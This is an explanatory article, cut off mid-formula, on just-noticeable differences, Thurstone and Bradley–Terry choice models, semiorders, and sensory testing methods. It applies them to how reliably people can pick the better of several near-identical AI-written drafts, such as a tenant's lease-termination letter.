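# Just-noticeable differences and human choice among near-identical AI outputs

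## What a discrimination threshold is and how it applies to choosing among AI outputs

A just-noticeable difference (JND), or discrimination threshold, is the smallest difference between two things that a person detects at a stated rate of success. Both terms come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical quantities such as weight or brightness to what people perceive. Researchers have measured JNDs for weights, lines and tones since the 1830s. The idea also applies when an AI system gives a person several versions of a text, design or plan to choose from.

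Suppose a tenant asks an AI system for a letter ending a lease and gets four drafts of about 150 words each. The drafts have the same structure and facts, and most of the same sentences. One opens with "I am writing to give notice", another with "This letter is to give notice", and a few more words differ further down. The tenant reads them, picks the third and sends it. How much of that letter did the tenant decide?

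The tenant's choice could not have changed the wording common to all four drafts. Choosing one of four conveys at most two bits of information, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers, and it reflects the tenant's judgment only if the tenant could tell which draft was better. Otherwise something else determined the choice, perhaps the order of the drafts on the screen. Shuffling the drafts and asking again a week later would give some indication of whether the preference was real. A tenant with a real preference would tend to pick the same draft again, compared with about one time in four for a tenant without one.

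### Weber's law

Ernst Heinrich Weber, a professor of anatomy in Leipzig, placed weights on people's hands and asked which was heavier. *Ueber den Tastsinn* ("On the Sense of Touch"), his German summary of work from a Latin treatise of 1834, reports that under the best conditions people can just distinguish 15 ounces from 14. The same ratio held for smaller units of weight. People with a good eye could just tell a 100 mm line from a 101 mm one, but they easily saw a difference of less than a millimetre between lines about 4 mm long. For musical tones the limit was about one part in 200. Weber concluded that people perceive the relative difference between two magnitudes, not the absolute one.

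Weber's law states that the just-noticeable difference (JND) is proportional to the starting magnitude: Δ*I* = *k* × *I*, where *I* is the starting magnitude, Δ*I* is the JND and *k* is a constant called the Weber fraction. If the Weber fraction for weight is 2%, the JND at 100 g is 2 g, so a person can just tell 100 g from 102 g. At 1,000 g the JND is 20 g, so a 2 g difference is only a tenth of a JND and the person will be close to guessing.

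The 2% is a round number for illustration. *The origins of money*, a study of prehistoric currency, points out that weight has no fixed Weber fraction, because the value depends on the testing method, how the experimenter calculates the threshold and the range of weights. The course page *October 22, 1850* gives about 4% for small lifted weights. In the experiment *Finger Posture and Finger Load are Perceived Independently*, six people lifted weights with their index fingers, and the JND was 8.2 g at 100 g and 23.3 g at 250 g. The fraction stayed roughly constant, at 8.2% and 9.3%, while the JND almost tripled.

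Weber also noticed that comparison depends on memory. People judged two weights best when the second followed the first immediately, and they did worse as the delay grew from 3 seconds to 20 or more. Someone comparing letters faces a longer delay, since most people take over half a minute to read 150 words, but the reader can go back to either letter.

### Fechner's scale and the limits of Weber's law

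Gustav Theodor Fechner, who invented the word "psychophysics", wanted a scale for sensation itself, not just a list of thresholds. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, notes that to derive this scale from Weber's result, Fechner had to assume that every JND is an equally large step in sensation, wherever on the scale it occurs, and that these steps add up as grams do.

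If both assumptions hold, Fechner's law follows by arithmetic. With a Weber fraction of 2%, each step multiplies the weight by 1.02, so *n* steps up from 100 g lead to 100 × 1.02ⁿ grams. Doubling the weight takes about 35 steps, whether from 100 g to 200 g or from 1,000 g to 2,000 g. Equal ratios of weight therefore add equal amounts of sensation, so sensation grows with the logarithm of weight. Fechner's law expresses this as *S* = *c* log(*I*/*I*₀), where *S* is the strength of the sensation, *I*₀ is the weakest stimulus a person can feel and *c* is a constant. Fechner (1987), in *My own viewpoint on mental measurement (1887)*, a translation of his last statement of the theory, cited astronomy as support. Astronomers had sorted stars by eye into classes that seemed equally far apart in brightness, and when others later measured the light, they found a roughly constant ratio between successive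 classes.

Fechner's contemporaries objected that he had no independent evidence for either assumption. In the twentieth century, the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to judge when one sound was twice as loud as another, or one weight half as heavy. He compared their answers with the count of JNDs and found that JNDs were not equal steps in sensation. Luchetti recounts how Stevens's power law eventually replaced Fechner's logarithm, though psychophysicists still debate how compatible the two formulas are. The dispute doesn't undermine Weber's law, which rests only on counts of right and wrong answers. But it does mean that a JND can be read only as the difference at which people answer correctly at a stated rate, not as a measure of how large that difference feels or how much they care about it.

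Fechner conceded that Weber's law seems to fail altogether for very small and very large stimuli. In *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* (Hiramatsu, Kimura and colleagues, 2015), nine adults lifted pairs of small objects and said whether the second was lighter or heavier than the first. The JND was 6% of the starting weight at 112 g but 29% at 10 g.

Animals also follow Weber's law on average, with many exceptions. In *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, Worsley, Schroeder and Dixit (2025) gathered 40 estimates from 34 studies of 29 species and fitted an exponent to each. The exponent is 1 if Weber's law holds exactly and 0 if only the absolute difference counts. The average exponent was 0.96, but only 13 of the 40 estimates approximately followed the law. The effect of magnitude was weaker than the law predicts in 8, stronger in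 10, reversed in 3 and not distinguishable from zero in 6. The law therefore describes the average well but is a poor basis for predicting an untested case, so charts, prices and texts each need their own tests.

### The psychometric function

"Threshold" suggests a sill, with perception on one side and nothing on the other. Experiments do not find one. To measure a threshold, an experimenter presents each size of difference many times and plots the proportion of correct answers. The curve through those points is the psychometric function, and it rises smoothly. In an example from García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026), in *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, an observer watched a small lamp light up twice and said which flash was longer, over 720 trials per session and ten different durations. A common choice of curve for such data is the logistic,

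Ψ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*b*(*x* − *a*)]),

where *x* is the duration of the test flash, *a* is the duration that the observer calls longer half the time, and *b* sets the steepness. The JND is the distance from the 50% point to the 75% point, which works out as (ln 3)/*b*. If the observer has no bias, the probability of a correct answer at a difference *d* is then 1 / (1 + 3^(−*d*/JND)), and this gives the following values.

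| Size of the difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none | 50% (guessing) |
| one tenth of a JND | 52.7% |
| a quarter of a JND | 56.8% |
| half a JND | 63.4% |
| one JND | 75% |
| two JNDs | 90% |

Accuracy does not change abruptly at the 75% threshold. At a tenth of a JND, 1,000 comparisons would yield about 527 correct answers, compared with about 500 from guessing. This advantage makes almost no difference to one person making one choice, but it would be detectable over enough choices. Fechner observed that people near the threshold feel uncertain, which is different from judging the two things equal.

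Since the curve has no break, researchers set the threshold by convention, usually halfway between the score expected from guessing and a perfect score. In a detection test, a person says whether a stimulus is present. The teaching text *Basics* explains that the lowest possible score is 0%, so the threshold is 50%. In a forced choice between two options, a person must pick one and can't answer "equal". Guessing scores 50%, so the threshold is 75%. *Perception of saccadic reaction time*, an experiment on people's sense of their own eye movements, used 75% for that reason. With four options, guessing scores 25%, so the threshold is 62.5%. The vision study *Spatiotemporal integration of visual stimuli* used this value when people had to identify one character among four. The same threshold would apply to the tenant's four drafts if one were known to be the right answer.

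Not every study uses the 75% convention, so published thresholds can be compared only if one knows which point they refer to. Hiramatsu and colleagues set theirs at 85% correct. On a logistic curve the 85% point lies about 1.6 times as far out as the 75% point, so their 6% threshold would be just under 4% by the 75% convention. The choice of curve also affects the threshold. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana drew two curves that were indistinguishable by eye, one a function of duration and the other of its logarithm, and obtained JNDs of 76.9 and 90.8 milliseconds. Weber's law itself is less sensitive to the convention. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* extends the law to any chosen probability of a correct pick, so the difference needed for 60% or 90% correct should also grow in proportion to the starting magnitude, with a different constant for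 each probability.

### "Are these different?" and "Which is better?"

An experimenter can ask a person two different questions about a pair, and the answers form different curves. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana show data from one observer who answered both questions about pairs of flashes. When the observer was asked which flash was longer, the answers formed an S-shaped curve that rose as the test flash lengthened. When the question was whether the flashes were the same or different, the curve changed direction near the point of equality, because a flash can differ by being either shorter or longer.

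Whether two flashes differ and which one is longer are both questions about duration. Animal studies suggest that detecting a difference and ranking stimuli are somewhat related tasks. Worsley and colleagues found no detectable difference in the exponent between animals that had to rank two stimuli and animals that only had to register that they differed. But they included only stimuli that vary on a clear scale starting from zero, such as size or loudness, and texts have no such scale. A reader can easily see that one draft has "promptly" where another has "soon" and have no idea which word is better. Being able to tell two texts apart is therefore weak evidence of being able to pick the better one, which is what a person choosing among AI outputs has to do.

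Recognising AI writing is a different task from choosing between AI outputs. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on news articles, some written by people and some by six language models, and found that participants could not reliably tell which were which. Readers who cannot tell whether a machine wrote an article might or might not rank two machine-written articles consistently.

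### Three gaps between two outputs

The tenant's drafts can differ in three ways, and it helps to keep separate names for them.

The surface difference between two outputs is how much they differ in wording, form or visible features. "I am writing to give notice" and "This letter is to give notice" differ modestly on the surface and probably in no other way. How easily people notice a surface difference depends on how the outputs are presented. Fechner described two rulers, one 100 units long and the other 101. They look the same length when laid end to end, but the extra unit is obvious when one is laid on top of the other. Software that highlights changed words can likewise make every surface difference between two drafts obvious without helping the reader judge which is better.

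The quality gap is how much better one output is than the other by the standard the person is asked to apply. For example, if the standard is completeness and only one of two drafts tells the landlord where to send the deposit, there is a quality gap that a careful reader can find.

The consequence gap is the difference between the results of acting on one output and acting on the other, whether or not anyone can see it beforehand. For example, one draft of a tenant's notice might contain "I will leave on 31 March" and another "I intend to leave on 31 March". Many tenants would think the second was just more polite, but a landlord who wanted another month's rent might argue that stating an intention to leave is not giving notice.

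Two outputs can differ in surface form, quality and consequences, and the size of one difference does not determine the size of the others. A complete rewording may leave quality unchanged, while changing one verb may cost someone a month's rent. A JND for surface difference therefore cannot replace a JND for quality, and neither limits the consequences of choosing by guesswork.

Anyone who relies on such picks as evidence of human judgment needs to know how small the quality gap can become before the picks are close to chance. It is not obvious that this point can be measured for something as complex as a letter or a plan. A balance can show which of two weights is heavier, but the standard for which of two letters is better usually comes from human judgment too. Luchetti finds a similar difficulty in Fechner's work, since Fechner had to justify his measure of sensation without any independent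 measure to check it against.

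## Theory: how a choice becomes a coin flip as two options converge

In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to place things on a scale when no instrument can measure them. People compare the things in pairs, such as two specimens of handwriting, and the method estimates how far apart the two are on that scale from how often people choose each one. This requires an assumption about how a person's impressions vary.

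### Thurstone's model

Suppose draft A of a letter is better than draft B by a small amount *g*, judged by the reader's standard. Each time the reader assesses a draft, their impression equals its true quality plus a random error. The errors for A and B are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation *s*. The reader picks whichever draft seems better at that moment, so they choose wrongly only when the errors favour B by more than *g*.

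The difference between the two impressions is *g* on average. Its variance is the sum of the two error variances, 2*s*², so its standard deviation is *s*√2. This gives

P(A wins) = Φ(*g* / (*s*√2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Φ reaches 75% at *z* = 0.674, so the JND is 0.674 × √2 × *s*, or about 0.95*s*. One JND of quality is therefore nearly as large as the typical error in judging a single draft.

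For small gaps, the curve is almost a straight line, P ≈ 0.5 + 0.28 *g*/*s*, so halving the gap halves the reader's advantage over guessing.

The win rate depends only on the ratio of *g* to *s*. If A beats B in 53% of comparisons, the drafts may be very close in quality or the reader may be tired, and we can't tell which from the picks alone. A JND for letter quality therefore depends on the kind of reader as well as on the letters.

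Averaging a reader's impressions from *n* judgments of the same pair would reduce the effective error by a factor of √*n*, if the errors were independent. For a gap of a tenth of a JND, the reader would need 100 judgments to be correct 75% of the time. A majority vote among separate picks would need about 160, because it ignores how strong each impression was. Neither method removes a recurring error, such as mistaking long words for good style.

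The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, replaces the normal curve with the logistic one already used for the psychometric function:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*u*_A − *u*_B)]),

where *u*_A and *u*_B are the qualities of the two options. Writing *v* for exp(*u*) turns this into *v*_A / (*v*_A + *v*_B), so each option wins in proportion to its value *v*. The JND is ln 3, or about 1.1 units of *u*. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, discusses how closely the two models are related. Thurstone's becomes equivalent to the logistic form if the errors follow a double exponential distribution instead of a normal one, and for choices between two options some other distributions have the same effect. Pairwise picks therefore cannot identify the exact form of the noise. For small gaps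 this hardly matters, as the middle columns of the table show.

| Quality gap | Better option wins, Thurstone | Better option wins, Bradley–Terry | Information in one pick, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| two JNDs (1.91*s*) | 91.1% | 90.0% | 0.57 bits |
| one JND (0.95*s*) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.19 bits |
| half a JND (0.48*s*) | 63.2% | 63.4% | 0.05 bits |
| a quarter of a JND (0.24*s*) | 56.7% | 56.8% | 0.013 bits |
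| a tenth of a JND (0.095*s*) | 52.7% | 52.7% | 0.002 bits |

### How much one pick reveals

The last column measures how much an observer learns from a pick about which option is better. An observer who starts out thinking A and B equally likely to be better has one bit of uncertainty. If the person picks the better option with probability *p*, the uncertainty left after the pick is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

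and the pick has supplied 1 − H(*p*) bits. That is about 0.19 bits at 75% correct and 0.007 bits at 55%.

If a person picks the better of two drafts 55% of the time, their choice of draft A should raise an observer's confidence that A is better from 50% to 55%. The choice is as definite as any other, but it is very weak evidence that A is better.

The information in each pick also shrinks faster than its accuracy. For *p* near one half, it is roughly 2.9 × (*p* − ½)² bits, so halving a small gap cuts the information to a quarter. It takes more than 26 picks at 55% accuracy to supply as much information as one pick at 75%, and about 90 picks when the options differ by a tenth of a JND.

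*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) applies a more general version of this calculation to robots that learn what people want by asking them to choose between two movements. The information in an answer equals the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the person's preferences. If the two movements are identical, both uncertainties are one bit, so the robot learns nothing from the answer.

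In one example, a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to move when it reaches for a plate, and it treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the preferred one. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second splits that range in half, so an error-free answer would give one bit of information. But the person cannot tell the two speeds apart, so the answer gives almost no information. A robot that chooses which options to show therefore has to account for what people can distinguish.

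Guessing between two nearly equal options loses little quality by the person's own standard. The expected loss is the quality gap multiplied by the probability of picking the worse option. In Thurstone's model, this is about 0.045*s* when the gap is a tenth of a JND. It peaks at about 0.24*s* when the gap is close to one JND, then falls because people rarely miss a large gap. This calculation covers only the quality gap, and the consequence gap may be much larger.

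### Hard thresholds and unnoticed steps

In Thurstone's model, even a tiny gap shifts the odds a little. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a model in which small gaps have no effect. Economists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) dropped that assumption because people cannot perfectly tell apart the utilities of different options, meaning how good each one is for them.

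*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is given 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. They will be indifferent between any cup and its neighbour, but not between the first and the last.

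Luce called a preference with this structure a semiorder. For a finite set of options, it is equivalent to a simple rule:

the person prefers *x* to *y* if and only if *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + δ,

where *u* is utility and δ is a fixed threshold. If *w* is preferred to *x* and *x* to *y*, then *w* and *y* are more than two thresholds apart, and no option can seem equal to both. That condition is part of the formal definition, and it limits how far indifference can stretch. If δ in the coffee example were worth half a cube throughout, cups up to 50 places apart would seem equally good, and the person would notice the difference at 51. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* draws the general conclusion that indifference cannot be transitive if JNDs are positive, so the standard economic model in effect sets the JND to zero.

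The same thing can happen to a letter over many rounds of revision. Suppose an AI system offers 100 successive revisions, each a tenth of a JND worse than the current draft, and a person accepts or rejects each one. If the person has a hard threshold and flips a coin whenever the two versions seem equal, they accept about 50 revisions and the letter ends up 5 JNDs worse. With smooth noise, they accept about 47 and it ends up 4.7 JNDs worse. Shown the original beside the final draft, the same person would choose the original about 99% of the time. Comparing each revision with the original as well as the current draft would reveal the decline much earlier, since ten accepted revisions add up to one JND. The letter declines steadily because every revision is worse. If revisions were as likely to improve it as to harm it, its quality would drift in no consistent direction.

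The coin flip in this example is an added assumption because, as Horan (2018) points out in *Threshold Luce Rules*, the semiorder model doesn't specify how people choose between options that seem equal to them. Luce's later model (1959), in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its value, has the opposite weakness, since it gives even a hopeless option some chance of being chosen.

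Horan combines the two models. The person first discards every option that is clearly inferior to another, then chooses among the rest in proportion to their values. If four drafts have values of 10, 9, 8 and 1, under the 1959 rule the person picks the worst draft once in 28 choices, however obvious its faults. If the person sees that it is inferior and discards it, the chances for the other three are 37%, 33% and 30%. The person's judgment has then ruled out one draft, but the choice among the other three is close to random.

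Another way to combine a threshold with noise is to let people answer that two options are about equal. Krishnan (1977), in *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models*, added a minimum perceivable difference to the logistic model. With *D* for the utility of A minus the utility of B, and δ for the minimum perceivable difference, Bıyık and colleagues write the probabilities in this form:

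P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[δ − *D*])

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp[δ + *D*])

P(about equal) = (exp[2δ] − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

One can interpret this as a person getting a noisy impression of *D* and choosing A if the impression exceeds δ, B if it falls below −δ, and "about equal" otherwise. The threshold applies to the impression, not the true gap. If δ is zero, the third answer disappears and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

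With the threshold δ set to 1, as in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, people would call two identical options "about equal" only 46% of the time. The other 54% of the time, noise would push their impression past the threshold and they would pick one. If the gap between the options were large enough for people to choose the better one 75% of the time when forced to pick, then allowing "about equal" would give 52% of answers for the better option, 11% for the worse and 37% for "about equal", so 83% of picks would be right. With a gap a tenth as large, only 54% of picks would be right. Allowing "about equal" therefore removes many doubtful picks, but the remaining ones are still unreliable when the options are nearly equal.

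Krishnan tested the model on how travellers got to the commuter rail service from Lindenwold, New Jersey, to Philadelphia. It was significantly better than the ordinary logistic model at predicting the choices of people whose data had not been used for fitting. *Thresholds and Transitivity in Stochastic Consumer Choice* extended the approach to more than two options. *Thresholds and Indifference in Stated Choice Surveys* allowed the threshold to vary at random, between people and with the circumstances of the choice. In its tests on synthetic and real data, models that ignored thresholds where they existed could produce errors in estimation and prediction.

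The two kinds of model are also hard to tell apart if the threshold δ varies from moment to moment, because averaging over many choices then produces a smooth curve, just as noise would. Even a fixed threshold is difficult to rule out at small gaps. At a tenth of a JND, it takes about 1,400 comparisons for the score predicted by smooth noise to be two standard errors above guessing. The models differ in practice only when someone adds up thousands of picks, which can recover a faint signal under smooth noise but not under a hard threshold.

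### Why similarity can make a choice easier

All of these calculations hold the noise fixed while the quality gap shrinks. In practice, making two options more alike can reduce the noise as well.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area, so the gap was the same whichever of the two it was paired with. Inmates chose correctly 85% of the time when the smaller rectangle had a similar shape and 67% when its shape was more different. In Thurstone's model, this means the noise was about 2.4 times as large for the pair with more different shapes.

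To represent this effect, He and Natenzon analyse a family of models known as moderate utility:

P(A wins) = F([*u*(A) − *u*(B)] / *d*(A, B)).

Here *d* measures how different the options are, and F is an increasing curve that gives 50% when the utilities are equal. Thurstone's model is a special case in which *d* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. This is *s*√2 when the errors are independent, and it falls to *s*√(2(1 − *r*)) when they have a correlation *r*, approaching zero as *r* approaches 1. Shared features produce such a correlation because a reader who overrates a paragraph that appears in both drafts overrates both drafts equally, so the mistake cancels when the reader compares them.

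The choice between two options therefore approaches a coin flip only if the quality gap shrinks faster than the noise in comparing them. For example, suppose a letter has twenty passages, and each contributes an equal and independent share of the reader's error. If the error for the whole letter is *s*, the error for one passage is *s*/√20.

Making two letters more alike can make it easier to pick the better one. In one pair, the whole quality gap of 0.3*s* comes from a single passage, where only one letter tells the landlord where to send the deposit. If the other nineteen passages differ in wording but not in quality, the reader picks the better letter 58% of the time. If those nineteen passages are identical, the reader's errors in judging them cancel, and the figure rises to 83%.

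In another pair, one letter is slightly better in every passage that differs. If all twenty passages differ and the gap is 1.34*s*, 83% of choices are correct. If nineteen of the passages are then made identical, the noise falls by a factor of about 4.5 but the gap falls by a factor of 20, so the greater similarity lowers accuracy to 58%, closer to chance.

In an intermediate case, each changed passage is equally likely to favour either letter. The advantages then partly offset one another, and the typical gap shrinks at the same rate as the noise, so average accuracy stays about the same as the letters converge. Knowing that two AI drafts share 95% of their text is therefore not enough to predict whether a reader can rank them.

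*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) applies the same idea to options with several features. In this theory, the ease of a comparison depends on the overall difference in value divided by the sum of the absolute differences on each feature. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on every feature, and it is low when large advantages and disadvantages offset each other.

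In the paper's example, phone plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. One alternative costs $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and another costs $32 plus $1.60. For someone who uses about 11.35 gigabytes a month, each alternative saves about $11.30 compared with Y. But the ratio is 0.99 for the first alternative and only 0.21 for the second, because the second plan's higher monthly fee offsets much of what it saves on usage. In experiments on options with several features, people made errors and contradicted their own earlier choices more than four times as often at the lowest ratios as at the highest.

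If two plans are the same except that one costs a cent less, the ratio is still 1, so this theory treats the choice as no harder than if the saving were ten dollars. That is reasonable for printed prices, which anyone can read. It is much less plausible for two letters that differ only in their opening line, because a reader can spot the changed words and still not know which version is better.

Counting changed words is not enough to predict how similar two options will seem. *Adding Small Differences Can Increase Similarity and Choice* reports that introducing a small difference in a previously identical feature can make two objects seem more alike. It proposes that this happens because small differences draw more attention than identical features do, and people average over the features they notice. The *d* in the moderate utility formula depends on how a person compares two options, so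 surface difference is at best a rough guide to it.

### What an even split can mean

If similarity affects the noise, a near-tie doesn't prove that two options are close in quality. In an example that He and Natenzon trace to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately chooses it over the first bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony. If the first bicycle and the pony had been nearly equal and easy to compare, the bell should have settled the choice. Adding a small, clear improvement to one option therefore helps show whether people are torn because the options are nearly equal or because they are hard to compare.

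Experiments with money give similar results. He and Natenzon describe a study in which researchers adjusted two lotteries, one riskier than the other, until each of 21 students found them about equally attractive. A third lottery was plainly better than the safer one. The students chose it over the safer one 95% of the time, but over the riskier one only 78% of the time. If choices depended only on how attractive each lottery was, the two figures should have been about the same.

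Si (2026) observes in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that a group's choices can split 60–40 between A and B either because everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 or because 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. If everyone is choosing noisily, a single pick gives an observer who starts with no idea which option is better about 0.03 bits of information on that question. If tastes are fixed, a pick reveals which option that person prefers, which gives an observer who knew only the 60–40 split about 0.97 bits.

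Fixed tastes can also imitate the effect of similarity. In an experiment on snacks that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. If all of them shared one scale of value and the noise were constant, the last figure should have been above 84%. One might conclude that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. But a population in which nobody ever hesitates produces the same percentages:

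- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks
- 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's
- 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat
- 3% rank KitKat first, then Fruit Snacks, then M&M's

In this experiment and another on how similar images look, Si found that differences between people explained the pooled choices better than differences in how hard the options were to compare.

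The objection is weaker for the rectangles, because area has a correct answer and taste cannot explain the errors, although some inmates may have consistently overestimated one shape. It is weaker still for Shubatt and Yang's experiments on options with several features, where the researchers set each option's value themselves and repeated some choices with the same people. Fixed tastes cannot explain why a person contradicts an earlier choice, so the higher inconsistency at low ratios suggests that individuals found those choices difficult. If two AI drafts split a group of readers evenly, shuffling the drafts and asking each reader again, as with the tenant's letters, would help show whether the readers have settled but opposite tastes or are guessing.

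## How a threshold is measured, and what a complex output requires

Measuring a reader's threshold for telling two drafts apart takes many comparisons at known sizes of difference, rather than a single choice. The result depends on which sizes the experimenter shows, what question they ask and how they turn the answers into a number.

### Choosing which differences to show

Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, tried three common procedures on the same people. Children aged 6 to 9 and adults watched two patches of moving dots, one after the other, and said which moved faster. One patch always moved at 1.5 degrees of visual angle per second, and the other moved faster.

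In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter fixes the sizes of difference beforehand. Manning and colleagues chose five speeds for the faster patch and showed each 16 times, in random order. This method measures the whole psychometric function, but if the experimenter guesses the threshold badly, most of the trials will use differences that are far too easy or too hard to detect.

A staircase adjusts the difference as the test goes on. In the version Manning and colleagues used, two correct answers in a row reduced the difference and one wrong answer increased it. The staircase settles where a step down is as likely as a step up. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, that happens when *p*² = ½, so *p* is 70.7%. On a logistic curve, this difference is about 0.8 of a JND by the 75% convention. The experimenter averages the differences at which the staircase changed direction.

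The third procedure, QUEST, keeps a running estimate of where the threshold probably lies and uses it to choose the next difference.

When Manning and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the average threshold was 1.20 degrees per second with constant stimuli, 1.19 with the staircase and 0.93 with QUEST. QUEST's own running estimate was 1.75, almost twice the value from the curve fitted to the same answers. Thresholds from different procedures are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same people and the same task.

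Constant stimuli are more practical for letters because the levels are fixed, so the experimenter can prepare and check every draft in advance. A staircase would require someone to produce a draft on the spot that is worse by exactly the next step.

### Choosing the question

In a same–different test, the person decides whether two things are the same, and also how large a difference has to seem before it counts. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, a review of taste testing, compare this cutoff to a yardstick whose length varies between people and from one moment to the next. Suppose one reader answers "different" for 70% of altered letters and 65% of identical pairs, while another does so for 40% of altered letters and 5% of identical pairs. The second reader is better at telling altered letters from identical ones, even though the first notices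 more of the alterations by this count. A forced choice avoids this problem because "equal" is not an available answer.

Food scientists often use the triangle test, in which a taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and has to pick the odd one out. A taster who guesses will be right a third of the time. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* warns that the test works only if the change under study is the sole difference between the products. A triangle test of three AI-written letters would have a similar limitation, because a reader could find the odd one from any changed word without knowing which letter is better. The procedure for paired preference tests from ASTM, a standards organisation, covers which of two samples people prefer, but not whether they perceive the samples as different.

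People also score lower on a triangle test than on a forced choice between the same two samples. Researchers convert both scores into *d*′ ("d prime"), the distance between the average impressions of two samples divided by the standard deviation of a single impression. In Thurstone's model, this is the ratio *g*/*s*. A *d*′ of 1 gives 76% correct when people choose which of two samples is stronger, but only about 42% in a triangle test, where tasters have to compare three noisy differences. In *Replacing Corn and Wheat in Layer Diets with Hulless Oats*, close to half the panellists could pick out eggs from hens on an oat diet. That corresponds to a *d*′ of 1.4 to 1.5, which would give about 85% correct in a choice of two.

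### Why "no difference found" is weak evidence

Two wine experiments produced the same score. In *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains*, 65 people did six triangle tests each and were right 42% of the time, which is strong evidence of a perceptible difference over 390 tests. In *Membrane Dialysis for Partial Dealcoholization of White Wines*, 14 of 33 tasters were right, also 42%, but statistical significance required 17, and the paper concluded that there were no perceptible differences.

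That conclusion does not follow. If the true rate were 42%, a panel of 33 would reach 17 correct answers less than one time in five. The paper's confidence interval for the share of people who could tell the wines apart also extended up to 34%.

To show that two things are practically indistinguishable, an experimenter has to say in advance how much detection would be tolerable. *Unveiling the Aromas and Sensory Evaluation of Hakko Sobacha*, a study of a fermented buckwheat drink, set the limit at 20% of the population. If 20% of tasters detect the difference and the rest guess, 47% of answers will be correct. Even if nobody can detect a difference, it takes about 85 tasters to have a four-in-five chance of ruling out 20% detection at the usual 5% error rate. A claim that users cannot tell two AI drafts apart likewise means little without the number of comparisons and the size of difference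 they could have detected.

### Catch pairs

People often state a preference between identical things. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) gave consumers pairs of potato chips, orange juices and cookies. In some pairs, the two samples were identical, yet most consumers reported a preference between them. This happened slightly more often when they were asked directly for a preference, with "no preference" as an option, than when they used rating scales.

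The share of people who state a preference between identical samples is a baseline. If 60% of readers state a preference between two identical letters, 65% doing so for two different letters is little evidence that they noticed a difference. The baseline also has sampling error. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, showed that an earlier statistical test raised too many false alarms unless the baseline came from a very large sample.

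Some researchers use "catch trial" to mean an easy question. Manning and colleagues, for instance, included 16 comparisons with a very fast patch to see how often people got an obvious answer wrong. A test of AI drafts needs easy pairs like these to detect inattention, as well as identical pairs to detect habits such as always picking the left-hand option.

### Fitting the curve

Once the answers are in, the experimenter fits a curve through them. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, use the general form

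Ψ(*x*) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) *F*(*x*),

where *x* is the size of the difference and *F* is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. The constant γ is the score from guessing, 0.5 in a choice of two. The lapse rate λ is the proportion of answers that are wrong however large the difference, because the person blinked, got bored or pressed the wrong key.

Leaving out λ can distort the fit badly. In Wichmann and Hill's example, an observer does 50 trials at each of six levels and answers the first 49 at the easiest level correctly. If the observer blinks on the last one and guesses wrong, the slope of the fitted curve drops from 1.05 to 0.56. An error on an easy trial is almost impossible under a curve that has to reach 100%, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make the error more probable. When Wichmann and Hill allowed λ to vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope was 1.06 despite the error.

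Estimating the lapse rate requires some trials easy enough for near-perfect performance, according to the documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves. Errors on those trials give a rough estimate directly. Someone who stops paying attention still guesses right half the time when choosing between two options, so Manning and colleagues doubled the error rate on easy trials to estimate how often people answered at random.

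Bias needs a separate term. Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions*, describe it as a shift in the point where the two options win equally often. For two drafts side by side, one can write

P(picks the left draft) = Φ(*g* / (*s*√2) + *c*),

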